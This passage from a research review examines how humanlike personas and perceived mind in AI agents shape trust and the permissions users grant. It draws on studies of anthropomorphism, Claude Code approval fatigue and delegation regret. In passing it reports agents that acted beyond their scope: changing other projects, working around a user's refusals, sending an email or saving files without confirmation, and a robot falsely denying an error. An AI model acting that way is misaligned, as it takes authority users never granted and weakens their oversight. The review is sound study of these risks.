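| Picture of a robot, behaviour modelled on a program | Find the pattern | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| "Computer algorithm", no picture | Find the pattern | 56 | 57 | 48 |
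| "Computer algorithm", no picture | Compare countries' populations | 59 | 63 | 59 |
| "Computer algorithm", no picture | Name the emotion on a face | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Participants thought the artificial agent was more confident in every task except naming emotions. The gap remained when the researchers removed the picture and replaced "robot" with "computer algorithm", so an agent doesn't need a humanlike body to seem sure of itself. The gap was somewhat smaller with the plainer description (9 points instead of 12), so humanlike descriptions may have some effect, but this compares separate experiments with different participants.

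In the first experiment, each extra second an agent took to answer also lowered its perceived confidence by about ten points. An assistant that almost instantly proposes deleting a folder might therefore seem more confident than one that takes a few seconds to check the folder's contents first.

In another of the experiments, which measured reliance, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves, then saw advice from either a person or an algorithm and could change their answer. The odds that they switched were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm, although both advisers were equally accurate. Participants were not asked how confident the advisers seemed, so the result cannot show that perceived confidence caused the switching. Colombatto and Fleming expect people to delegate more to systems that seem confident, but their participants did not delegate anything.

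The last experiment tested where these impressions of confidence come from. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms make choices and saw after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then, without telling participants, the researchers made both right 65% of the time and stopped giving feedback. The algorithm that had done better at first still seemed more confident, at 59 compared with 55, and participants rated it as more competent and trustworthy.

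Encouragingly, people responded to accuracy when they had feedback, which the ChatGPT study did not give them. But their impressions also outlasted the performance that created them. An assistant that handled invoices well last month could still seem competent after an update made it worse, and its user might see no reason to reduce its access.

### Judging what a machine should be allowed to do

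Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, came closer to measuring permission by asking whether a machine should be allowed to make a decision at all. In one study, participants read about parole decisions made by either a supercomputer called CompNet or a human committee. They rated how permissible it was for the decision-maker to make these decisions on a five-point scale, which included whether it "should be forbidden from making these decisions". CompNet averaged 1.8 and the committee 3.4.

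Participants saw somewhat less agency in CompNet than in the committee (2.7 versus 3.9) and far less experience (1.2 versus 3.7). Both differences statistically accounted for part of the gap in permissibility, with agency accounting for more. Both also accounted for part of the gap in two stories about a risky operation and a drone strike, but there experience accounted for more. Participants read in those stories that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which probably made them think more about feeling.

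A lack of feeling may count against a machine when the decision is a moral one, even though seeming to feel did not increase trust in ChatGPT's advice on populations. But when Bigman and Gray made the machine seem more able to feel in a later study, people were still just as averse to letting it make the decision. Greater expertise made the machine more acceptable, but only when the description made its advantage especially obvious. People also accepted the machine more when it only advised and a person made the final decision.

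These results suggest that competence and narrower authority win more acceptance for machines than apparent emotion does. But the people surveyed had nothing at stake and were judging what machines in general should do. Someone choosing settings for an email assistant is deciding about their own messages, and few of those choices resemble decisions about parole or surgery.

### When feeling might matter more

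Personal tasks are the most likely exception. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence when people want advice about relationships or mental health. Jang, Lee and Song (2026) partly tested this in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*. In their study, 193 Korean students completed a short scripted session on stress, relationships and time management with an AI counsellor called Cure. Cure was shown as either a faceless device or a photograph of a woman. It gave plain facts, retold a painful experience that it said someone had described to it, or described such an experience as its own and said how bad it had felt.

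Students then rated their trust in Cure's ability as a counsellor from 1 to 7. Deep disclosure, in which Cure claimed to have feelings, raised trust only when Cure looked human and therefore capable of feeling. Trust in the human-looking Cure was 3.2 with plain facts and 4.3 with deep disclosure. When Cure looked like a machine, trust was 4.1 with plain facts and 3.6 with deep disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance.

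Even that gain was limited, since a human-looking counsellor that disclosed deep feelings scored about the same as a machine-looking one that disclosed nothing. The human photograph may have led students to expect warmth, and the disclosures may mostly have made up for their disappointment. The study also measured what students said about Cure's competence after choosing from prewritten replies, and none of them had to act on its advice or give it access to their records.

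This evidence suggests that a persona conveying competence will usually affect permissions more than one conveying emotion. Suppose Mia, the email assistant, asks for permission to send invoices. "I checked each address against your last five invoices" is more likely to persuade the user than "I'm so happy to help!" It would also be a better reason to agree, provided that Mia did check the addresses. Otherwise, the user would be granting access only because Mia sounded competent.

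Perceived agency could matter most for which actions people allow, because sending, deleting and paying depend on judgement and self-control. Perceived experience could matter more for which data they share. For example, a user going through a divorce might let a warm assistant read messages they would keep from a cold one, but still not let it reply to the lawyer. None of these experiments measured which actions people allowed or which data they shared.

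Apparent feeling may also affect access without involving trust. In the dictator game, people gave more to robots that could supposedly feel pain, though they had nothing to gain from it. If that kindness extends to software, a user who no longer needs Mia might put off disconnecting it because doing so seems unkind. Mia would then keep its access to the mailbox, even if the user had never thought it was especially good at handling email.

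## Does humanlike design change what people do or only what they say?

Designers can influence how much mind a user sees in an assistant only indirectly, through its name, voice, picture and manner. Companies often choose humanlike ones because users seem to enjoy them. Humanlike features usually make an agent seem more human and often make people like it more, but their effect on trust is much less consistent. In most of the experiments that recorded behaviour as well as opinions, people relied on the humanlike version no more than on the plain one, and sometimes less.

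### A self-driving car with a name

The best-known evidence for an effect comes from a driving-simulator experiment reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). It compared an ordinary car, a self-driving car, and a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. General Motors funded the work. As Epley explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, carmakers worried less about building self-driving cars than about getting people to use them.

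People in the car with the name and voice said they trusted it more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*. They also stayed calmer during a simulated accident, as measured by heart rate, and blamed the car less for it. In Slate (2014), Waytz concluded that people readily credit such cars with humanlike intelligence, and that the more humanlike features a car has, the more they trust it to drive competently.

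A calm heart rate is better evidence than a questionnaire because people can't easily adjust it to please an experimenter, but it doesn't measure a decision about control. The researchers decided which car each person got, so nobody handed over more of the driving because the car had a name. The name, gender and voice were also combined in the same car, and a voice may reassure drivers simply by keeping them informed. In 2014, hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car. If Heyselaar is right that people stop treating a technology socially as it becomes familiar, the same cues may have less effect now.

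### A financial adviser called David

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, was called either David or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly, conversational style or a distant, procedural one. Each person saw one of the eight combinations and got a concrete recommendation. They then rated how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted its competence and its goodwill, and how risky following the advice would be, mostly on seven-point scales.

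The friendly writing style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.29 points and the photo by 0.20. The name made no difference. None of the cues, alone or in combination, reliably changed either kind of trust.

The evidence for an effect comes instead from differences between people. Those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence saw less risk in its advice. Reani and colleagues infer that seeming human lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. The table shows how risk ratings changed with each extra point of perceived humanlikeness among people who rated their own financial knowledge well below or well above the average.

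| Financial knowledge | Change in perceived risk through trust in competence | Other change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser humanlike thought its advice slightly less risky, while knowledgeable people who found it humanlike thought its advice slightly riskier on balance. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts take a warm tone as a sign of less rigorous calculation, or even as a sales pitch.

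These are tiny amounts on a seven-point scale, and they are correlations. Participants filled in all the ratings right after the conversation, so people who already trusted chatbots may have rated this one higher on everything. The randomised part of the study avoids that problem and found no effect on trust, but it was not a very sensitive test. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher on humanlikeness than the most machinelike one. Even if the link with trust were entirely causal, that would raise trust in the adviser's competence by only about 0.12 points, which would be easy to miss with groups of roughly 157 people. Participants also did not invest any money.

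Reani and colleagues had expected humanlike design to raise trust partly because meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found that it does so for robots. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites two of these, by Hancock and colleagues (2011) and Roesler and colleagues (2021), as evidence that trust rises with anthropomorphism. The 2011 analysis also linked trust to a robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate.

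A positive average is hard to apply to permissions because studies measure different things. According to *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, a literature review followed by two online studies, researchers have measured anthropomorphism very inconsistently. Measures of trust also vary. Some studies ask people whether they trust a robot and others count how often people take its advice, so an average across both could be positive even if only the first kind found an effect. Experiments that measured both what people said and what the same people did are more useful.

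### The same chatbot in six countries

The largest of these is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects in their own languages. For some people, the chatbot had a local name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied how long it took to reply. For others, it had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The researchers also varied whether it was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions or kept to the facts. Everyone knew they were talking to a language model. Afterwards, they played a trust game with it, using 100 points they could exchange for money.

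The version with both humanlike features scored 0.39 higher than the plainest version on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, but people's behavior showed no extra trust in it. The difference in points sent was almost exactly zero (*d* = 0.002), and the study was large enough to rule out even a small effect (*d* = 0.2). Across the six countries, people also didn't say they trusted it more.

However, people who got the most humanlike version sent more messages than those who got the plainest (*d* = 0.25). So humanlike design did change behaviour, but not the behaviour that exposed people to a loss. This matters for an email assistant because a user who chats more with Mia also tells it more, and could end up sharing a good deal of personal information without deciding to trust it.

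The game may have understated any effect on trust. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to hold back whether or not it uses emoji. A short chat on an everyday subject also gives people little basis for deciding how far to trust a program with money.

The effects seemed to differ by country. In Brazil, humanlike design made people say they trusted the chatbot more, wanted to use it again and could see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name and informal style but no added warmth lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But they call these results exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The study also compared three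 versions on several outcomes in six countries, so some differences would probably have appeared by chance. A persona tested in one country may not work the same way in another, but it is too early to say which countries will react badly.

### Liking one agent and following another

*More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) found a clearer split between opinions and behaviour. Participants worked towards a shared goal with an agent that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human, and they could adopt or ignore its advice. They said they trusted the more humanlike agents more, but they didn't take more advice from them. Only the quality of the advice affected how much of it they took.

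This is good news for calibrated trust, and it contrasts with Colombatto and colleagues' population quiz, in which people took no more of ChatGPT's advice when it was better. A likely reason is that the quiz never revealed the answers, whereas people who keep working on a joint task have more chance to notice bad advice. A study of voice assistants in teams, *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, had a similar result. The assistant's helpfulness changed how trustworthy it seemed and how well the team did, but a more human voice changed neither.

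In some experiments, the humanlike agent had less influence. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025) summarises four studies comparing humanlike and robotic voice agents. In the first, people answered trivia questions, learned the agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the more they liked it and the less often they switched to its answer.

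The second study used moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has charged too little. People again liked the humanlike agent better and followed the robotic one more, whether the agent's advice was moral or not. This is stronger evidence than the trivia result, which compares people who perceived the agent differently, so other differences between those people could explain it.

In the third study, people played a prisoner's dilemma with either a humanlike or a robotic agent. Cooperation with the humanlike agent fell as the game went on, and some people retaliated against it even though this lowered their own score. Cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. People seem to have treated the humanlike agent as a partner who had wronged them, and the robotic one as part of the game.

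The fourth study, a simulated ride in an automated car, was the most realistic and had the most mixed results. People consistently preferred the humanlike agent, but whether they complied depended on the type of agent, how the car drove and what was happening on the road. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) concludes that robotic agents work better wherever safety depends on compliance, which is a broader claim than the car study supports. Compliance also isn't always safe, since a friendly agent can make bad suggestions.

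### Why the two come apart

The simplest explanation is that people who say they trust an agent are often describing how much they like it. In the investment study, perceived humanlikeness was more closely related to trust in the adviser's goodwill (a correlation of 0.59) than to trust in its competence (0.39). Only trust in its competence was associated with lower perceived risk. Trust in its goodwill was associated with slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and had no association with it in another. A user can be sure that Mia means well and still not want it to send a contract.

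Humanlike cues also don't seem to make an agent look more capable. In the six-country study, they didn't change ratings of the chatbot's intelligence or competence, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is why trust didn't change either. In experiments by Oudah and colleagues, people entrusted more money to robots they believed could plan and control themselves. That fits the explanation, since an emoji gives people no reason to think a chatbot can plan.

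An earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, of 1,100 people in ten countries, suggests that people judge how human a chatbot seems more by how it converses than by whether it has a mind. Asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked directly. People can evidently find a chatbot humanlike without thinking much about whether it has a mind, and that impression alone probably doesn't determine how much they rely on it.

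None of this explains why people would follow a humanlike agent less. Scott-Sharoni's explanation begins with automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. An agent that sounds human loses some of this advantage, and people also hold it to a higher social standard, so it can disappoint them in more ways. Automation bias fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people think a plain "computer algorithm" is surer of its answers than a person is. The higher social standard fits the retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma. Still, Scott-Sharoni's experiments show the pattern more clearly than its cause.

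Whether people prefer a humanlike chatbot also depends on the task. Hüholt's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports three experiments carried out with colleagues. In the first, 113 people watched two versions of a chatbot at work and chose the one they preferred for the job. The humanlike version said "I", greeted the user, expressed concern and used emoticons. For a chatbot that gives mental health advice, 63% chose the humanlike version, compared with 30% for one that runs the lights and heating in a house.

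The second experiment asked 153 people what mental capacities a helper should have for different jobs. They wanted a helper that would discuss mental health or a moral question to have more capacity to feel than one that would write code or look up information. They wanted about the same high level of agency, meaning the ability to plan and think, for all of these jobs. So people may welcome a warm persona for some jobs and not others.

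In the third experiment, 179 students did all four kinds of task with ChatGPT. They saw slightly more agency and experience in it during the mental health and moral discussions than during the coding and searching, yet trusted it slightly less (by 0.16 points). Perceived mind went with more trust within this experiment, which offset part of the drop, but the type of task had a larger effect. The drop therefore shows that people are warier of a machine when the job seems to call for a human, not that humanlike design puts them off. Designers are also most likely to give a machine a humanlike manner for those jobs, so comparing a friendly counselling bot with a plain coding tool would confuse the effect of the design with the effect of the task.

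Managing an email account involves both sorts of job. Sorting receipts is close to what people expect of a computer, while replying to a bereaved colleague is close to what they expect of a person. A user might let Mia file receipts unsupervised but insist on sending the condolence replies personally, even if they enjoy Mia's warm drafts. That user would value the humanlike persona most in the task where they grant Mia the least authority.

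### After a mistake

Most of these experiments test whether people come to trust an agent in the first place. Permissions also depend on whether people revoke an agent's access if it later starts making mistakes.

In 2016, De Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers declined less as the advice got worse, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. Yet Hüholt cites the same work as evidence that making decision aids more humanlike doesn't increase trust in them. Both can be true, since people may initially trust a humanlike agent no more than a plain one but lose that trust more slowly.

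If a humanlike design slows the loss of trust as an agent's advice gets worse, that would be a problem for permissions, because people would keep relying on the agent for longer than they should. An experiment that measured only first impressions would not detect this effect.

Scott-Sharoni's prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which people punished the humanlike agent more, seems to conflict with this. The results may differ because people often forgive an adviser's bad answers as mistakes, whereas a partner that refuses to cooperate looks selfish. If users draw the same distinction, they may be patient when Mia misfiles a message but quick to cut its access when it seems to have secretly acted against their wishes.

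What an agent says after an error can matter too. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, three of them wrong, and the person checked each one against a serial number. Depending on the group, the robot apologised after each error, denied fault, promised to do better or said nothing. In a fifth group it made no errors. People rated the robot's agency and experience after a short practice round, and rated their trust in it before and after each error.

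The table shows how much better trust held up for each extra point of experience that people had seen in the robot.

| Robot's response to an error | Difference in trust per extra point of perceived experience |
|---|---|
| Apology | +0.44 |
| Denial | +0.32 |
| Silence | +0.15 (could be chance) |
| Promise | −0.01 (could be chance) |

An apology worked better on people who thought the robot could feel, presumably because they were more likely to think the apology was sincere. Esterwood and Robert draw the same conclusion about denials, but the evidence is weaker because the figure for denials does not differ reliably from that for silence. How much agency people saw in the robot made no detectable difference to how well any of the responses worked. The researchers suggest that a robot that seems to act on purpose may also seem more to blame.

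So perceived experience, which seemed to do little for trust when people entrusted money or took factual advice, may matter more once something has gone wrong. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control how much feeling people saw in the robot. They also measured trust with a questionnaire, and participants had to check every box and keep working with the robot whatever they thought of it.

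The robot picked three wrong boxes out of ten whether it apologised or stayed silent, so any trust that an apology saved was unearned. In its denial, the robot falsely claimed to have picked the right box.

Suppose Mia sends an invoice to the wrong client and then writes, "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible about this." A user who thinks Mia can feel may accept the apology and leave its permission to send switched on. A user who sees only software is more likely to ask what caused the error. If Mia autocompleted the address and picked the wrong contact, it will make the same mistake again, despite the apology, until somebody fixes the address book or makes Mia ask before sending.

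## How do people decide what an agent may do?

When people explain why they let an agent do something, they mostly mention what the action could damage, how far it reaches and whether the task needs it. Trust in the agent also matters, but fewer people mention it. In practice, people approve far more than these explanations suggest, partly because they get tired of reading requests. The main studies of these decisions neither varied the agent's persona nor measured how much of a mind people thought it had, so they show what else influences permissions but not whether persona or perceived mind does.

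### What programmers say they allow

The fullest account of these decisions comes from programmers, who can face dozens of permission requests a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns held more widely. Twelve of the interviewees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Such an agent chooses its own steps, so it may ask to do things the user never thought of.

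The researchers turned the interviewees' comments into survey options. The table shows how many of the 107 people who answered the permission questions chose each one.

| Effect on the decision | Feature of the request | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
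| More likely to grant | Tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards against risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Full control of the computer ("root" access) | 56.1% |
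| Would never grant | Deleting files | 23.4% |

Almost all respondents found read-only access easier to grant than other kinds, but most would never let an agent see sensitive data.

The 58.9% who would never share their email with a coding agent might answer differently about Mia, the email assistant. A coding agent rarely needs anyone's email, so some of these people may have refused because the request made no sense for the job. Several interviewees judged requests by whether they fitted the task, and one would probably decline any that seemed unrelated. An earlier user study by Wu and colleagues also found that people's choices about data access depend on context.

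People also consider whether they can undo an action. One interviewee, who had seen an agent ask to delete the computer's entire C drive, questions deletion requests, prefers to do any justified deletion by hand, and keeps backups.

More people chose an isolated environment than chose a trusted tool or vendor. Isolation makes trust less necessary because it limits the damage an agent can do, even if its judgement is terrible. Interviewees who relied on trust attributed it to experience with a particular agent or model, the vendor's reputation, or safeguards. None of these reasons concerns an agent's manner, although the interviews didn't focus on that. Trust also had limits. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

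The percentages show how many people chose each consideration, not how much it mattered to them. Someone who chose both bounded access and a trusted vendor might care a great deal about one and hardly at all about the other.

An agent may overreach even when a person chooses its permissions carefully. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it also changed others. Another refused several requests during a debugging session. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that "deny" can mean either "don't take this step" or "don't solve the problem this way", and that users need a way to say which they mean.

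All of this is self-reported by volunteers, and their answers aren't entirely consistent. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Another question found that 33.6% had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The respondents also work with software for a living, and other people would presumably find it harder to tell a dangerous command from a harmless one.

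### Approval fatigue

One interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of using a faster tool. People who face this many requests tend to stop reading them. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

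A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who studies each one will still approve 97%. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to check whether they reject the dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a study of coding. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study couldn't track whether the same person became less likely to refuse over a session.

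The testers did worse than the survey would suggest, since 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people probably do somewhat better with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. In Yan's trial of three permission designs, people likewise explicitly approved most of the agent's overreach.

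People push back more when they can easily see how a request relates to their goals. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, whereas a single command may be a line of code whose purpose isn't obvious. However, the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution, because users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one.

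Fatigue can also lead people to grant wider and more lasting access. A tired user who clicks "don't ask again" approves the current request and also ones the agent hasn't made yet. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

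Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Suppose Mia's user approves forty replies in a row while hurrying to catch a train. If the software then lets Mia send replies without asking, it will have based a standing permission on approvals the user gave without paying attention.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how these choices change with experience, because it records the permissions people gave rather than their opinions. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

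Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step beforehand, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

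That is plausible, and it fits the programmers' survey, in which 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents at work. But interrupting can't fully replace approving, because by the time a user notices that Mia has sent the wrong attachment, the client has it. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about forbidden actions. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by likely reason, and the most common reasons were supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and dealing with work that was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

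Anthropic suggests that the rise in automatic approval reflects steadily growing trust. Some of the rise may come from habit or fatigue, or from people eventually changing a default setting that requires approval for every action. People who dislike working this way may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more permissive users in the data.

Some of the change seems deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as would be expected if staff's trust was calibrated. But programmers can usually see whether code works, and can often restore an earlier version if it doesn't, whereas Mia's user has no such test for whether an email is tactless.

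### What would people hand over in everyday life?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant was given nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life and work, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The ratings measure willingness to delegate in hypothetical cases, since participants didn't use a real agent or give one access to anything.

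Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). In communication, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in a quarter of cases. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for handing over everything and 18.7% for handing over nothing, so an average of about 2 can include people who want very different settings.

Trust in the agent predicted these preferences better than any other measure. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation, after adjusting for the area of life, people's background and their other answers. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before (0.16), and slightly less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling (−0.08 per point).

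Concern about privacy made almost no difference once the model included these other factors, but this doesn't mean people don't care about it. Privacy worries were highest for mental health and finance, and a person who fears that an agent will leak their bank details probably says they trust it less. The effect of that fear would then appear in the model as an effect of trust.

The link with trust is also only a correlation, and general enthusiasm for an imaginary task could raise both answers. Wheeler and colleagues left the agent out of the pictures that accompanied each task to avoid suggesting a particular appearance, so people may have had very different ideas of what they were trusting.

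In their own words, some people described what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. People trusted a human working with an AI (3.43) about as much as a human alone (3.41), and both more than an AI alone (3.02).

It is unclear how many people want the final say over what an AI does. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the AI's actions, while 48.0% asked it to carry out the task or take an action itself. But the researchers asked how people would like the AI to perform the task, not who should have the final say, so some people may have assumed they would have it. If so, an agent that treats a request to "book the appointment" as full authority will surprise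 them.

### Regretting an action that worked

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) study that kind of surprise. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

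| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking for confirmation, even though most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret over what an agent did without authorisation rather than over errors in how it did it.

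It is debatable whether OpenClaw lacked authorisation, because its task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students had given OpenClaw a permission that they regretted giving once they saw it used.

OpenClaw overreached more clearly in a smaller incident, when it saved the schedule as a file without being asked. Eight students were surprised to find the file. It did no harm and the schedule was useful, but they learned that the agent could change things on the computer without telling them.

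Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Submitting the wrong assignment could cost a student a grade, yet few participants wanted the agent to ask first in that task. However, OpenClaw only checked the files and never submitted anything, which weakens the comparison. OpenClaw also performed worst on the email task, which could explain some of the lower trust there. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, and that they would need to vary reversibility and visibility separately to know which matters.

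Students were also asked to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. Even so, their average wish for approval was 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other task. They were relaxed about letting the same agent search their files, so a single setting for how far they trust OpenClaw would have suited none of them.

### Cautious answers and shared passwords

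Surveys of the wider public also find a strong preference for agents that ask before acting. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than a thousand people preferred such an agent for high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if asking made it slower. Almost none had let an AI handle their finances. The findings feed into a forum on agents whose partners include Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, which have a commercial interest in the answer. It is also much easier to accept a slower agent in a survey than after dozens of prompts in a single day.

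Some people have since been much less cautious and given AI agents the login details for their bank accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large US banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts, generally for this reason. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said many cases were just customers handing over a username or password. Several banks have started restricting outside agents, and most now allow read-only access or are moving towards it. The *Scoop* report relies on unnamed sources and gives no numbers, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

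Sharing a password can give an agent all the access the account owner has, both to see the balance and to move money, until the owner changes the password. The owner doesn't really choose which permissions to give. A customer who only wanted help with a budget may have had no way to give narrower access. If so, offering read-only access would solve the problem without changing anyone's opinion of the agent.

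People may also give an agent permissions simply because it is useful. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Those who felt that AI made them more capable kept using it after it made serious mistakes. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure while giving him investment advice laughed it off, saying he had never trusted it in the first place. The researchers, several of them at Google, studied use, not permissions. If the same attitude extends to permissions, some people will give an agent access they don't trust it with because going without its help seems worse.

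### Where a perceived mind could come in

Nobody has compared all the influences on permissions in one study, so any ranking has to be based on different kinds of evidence. Going by what people say, risk matters most, including whether they can undo the action and who else will see it. Scope is close behind, followed by whether the request fits the task. Trust in the agent or its maker probably comes fourth. It was the strongest predictor in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, but they didn't vary what the agent could access or damage, so their result doesn't show that trust matters more than risk or scope.

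People rarely give familiarity with an agent as a reason for granting it access, yet familiarity may have the largest effect on what they approve, because it gradually reduces the attention they need to judge the other factors. An experienced user may know exactly which tasks an agent handles well but may also have stopped reading its permission requests.

Seeing a mind in an agent could affect what people permit it to do by changing how much they trust it, but the average effect would probably be small. A persona might raise trust by a tenth of a point, about as much as David's humanlike design might have raised trust in his financial competence. Even if the link Wheeler and colleagues found between trust and desired automation is entirely causal, that increase would raise desired automation by about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A persona that made an agent seem much better at planning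 might have a larger effect.

Whether people expect an agent to understand their intent could matter more. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a piece of software. The agent targeted the copies on a remote server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. People don't spell out limits like this to colleagues, because a colleague can usually infer them. If Mia seems to understand what its user means, the user may turn on deletion for the whole mailbox and ask it to clear out the junk. Someone who thought of Mia as a mail filter would be more likely to list the senders whose messages it could delete. The first user has given Mia wider access without deciding that it is more reliable, and may not see that access as a risk at all.

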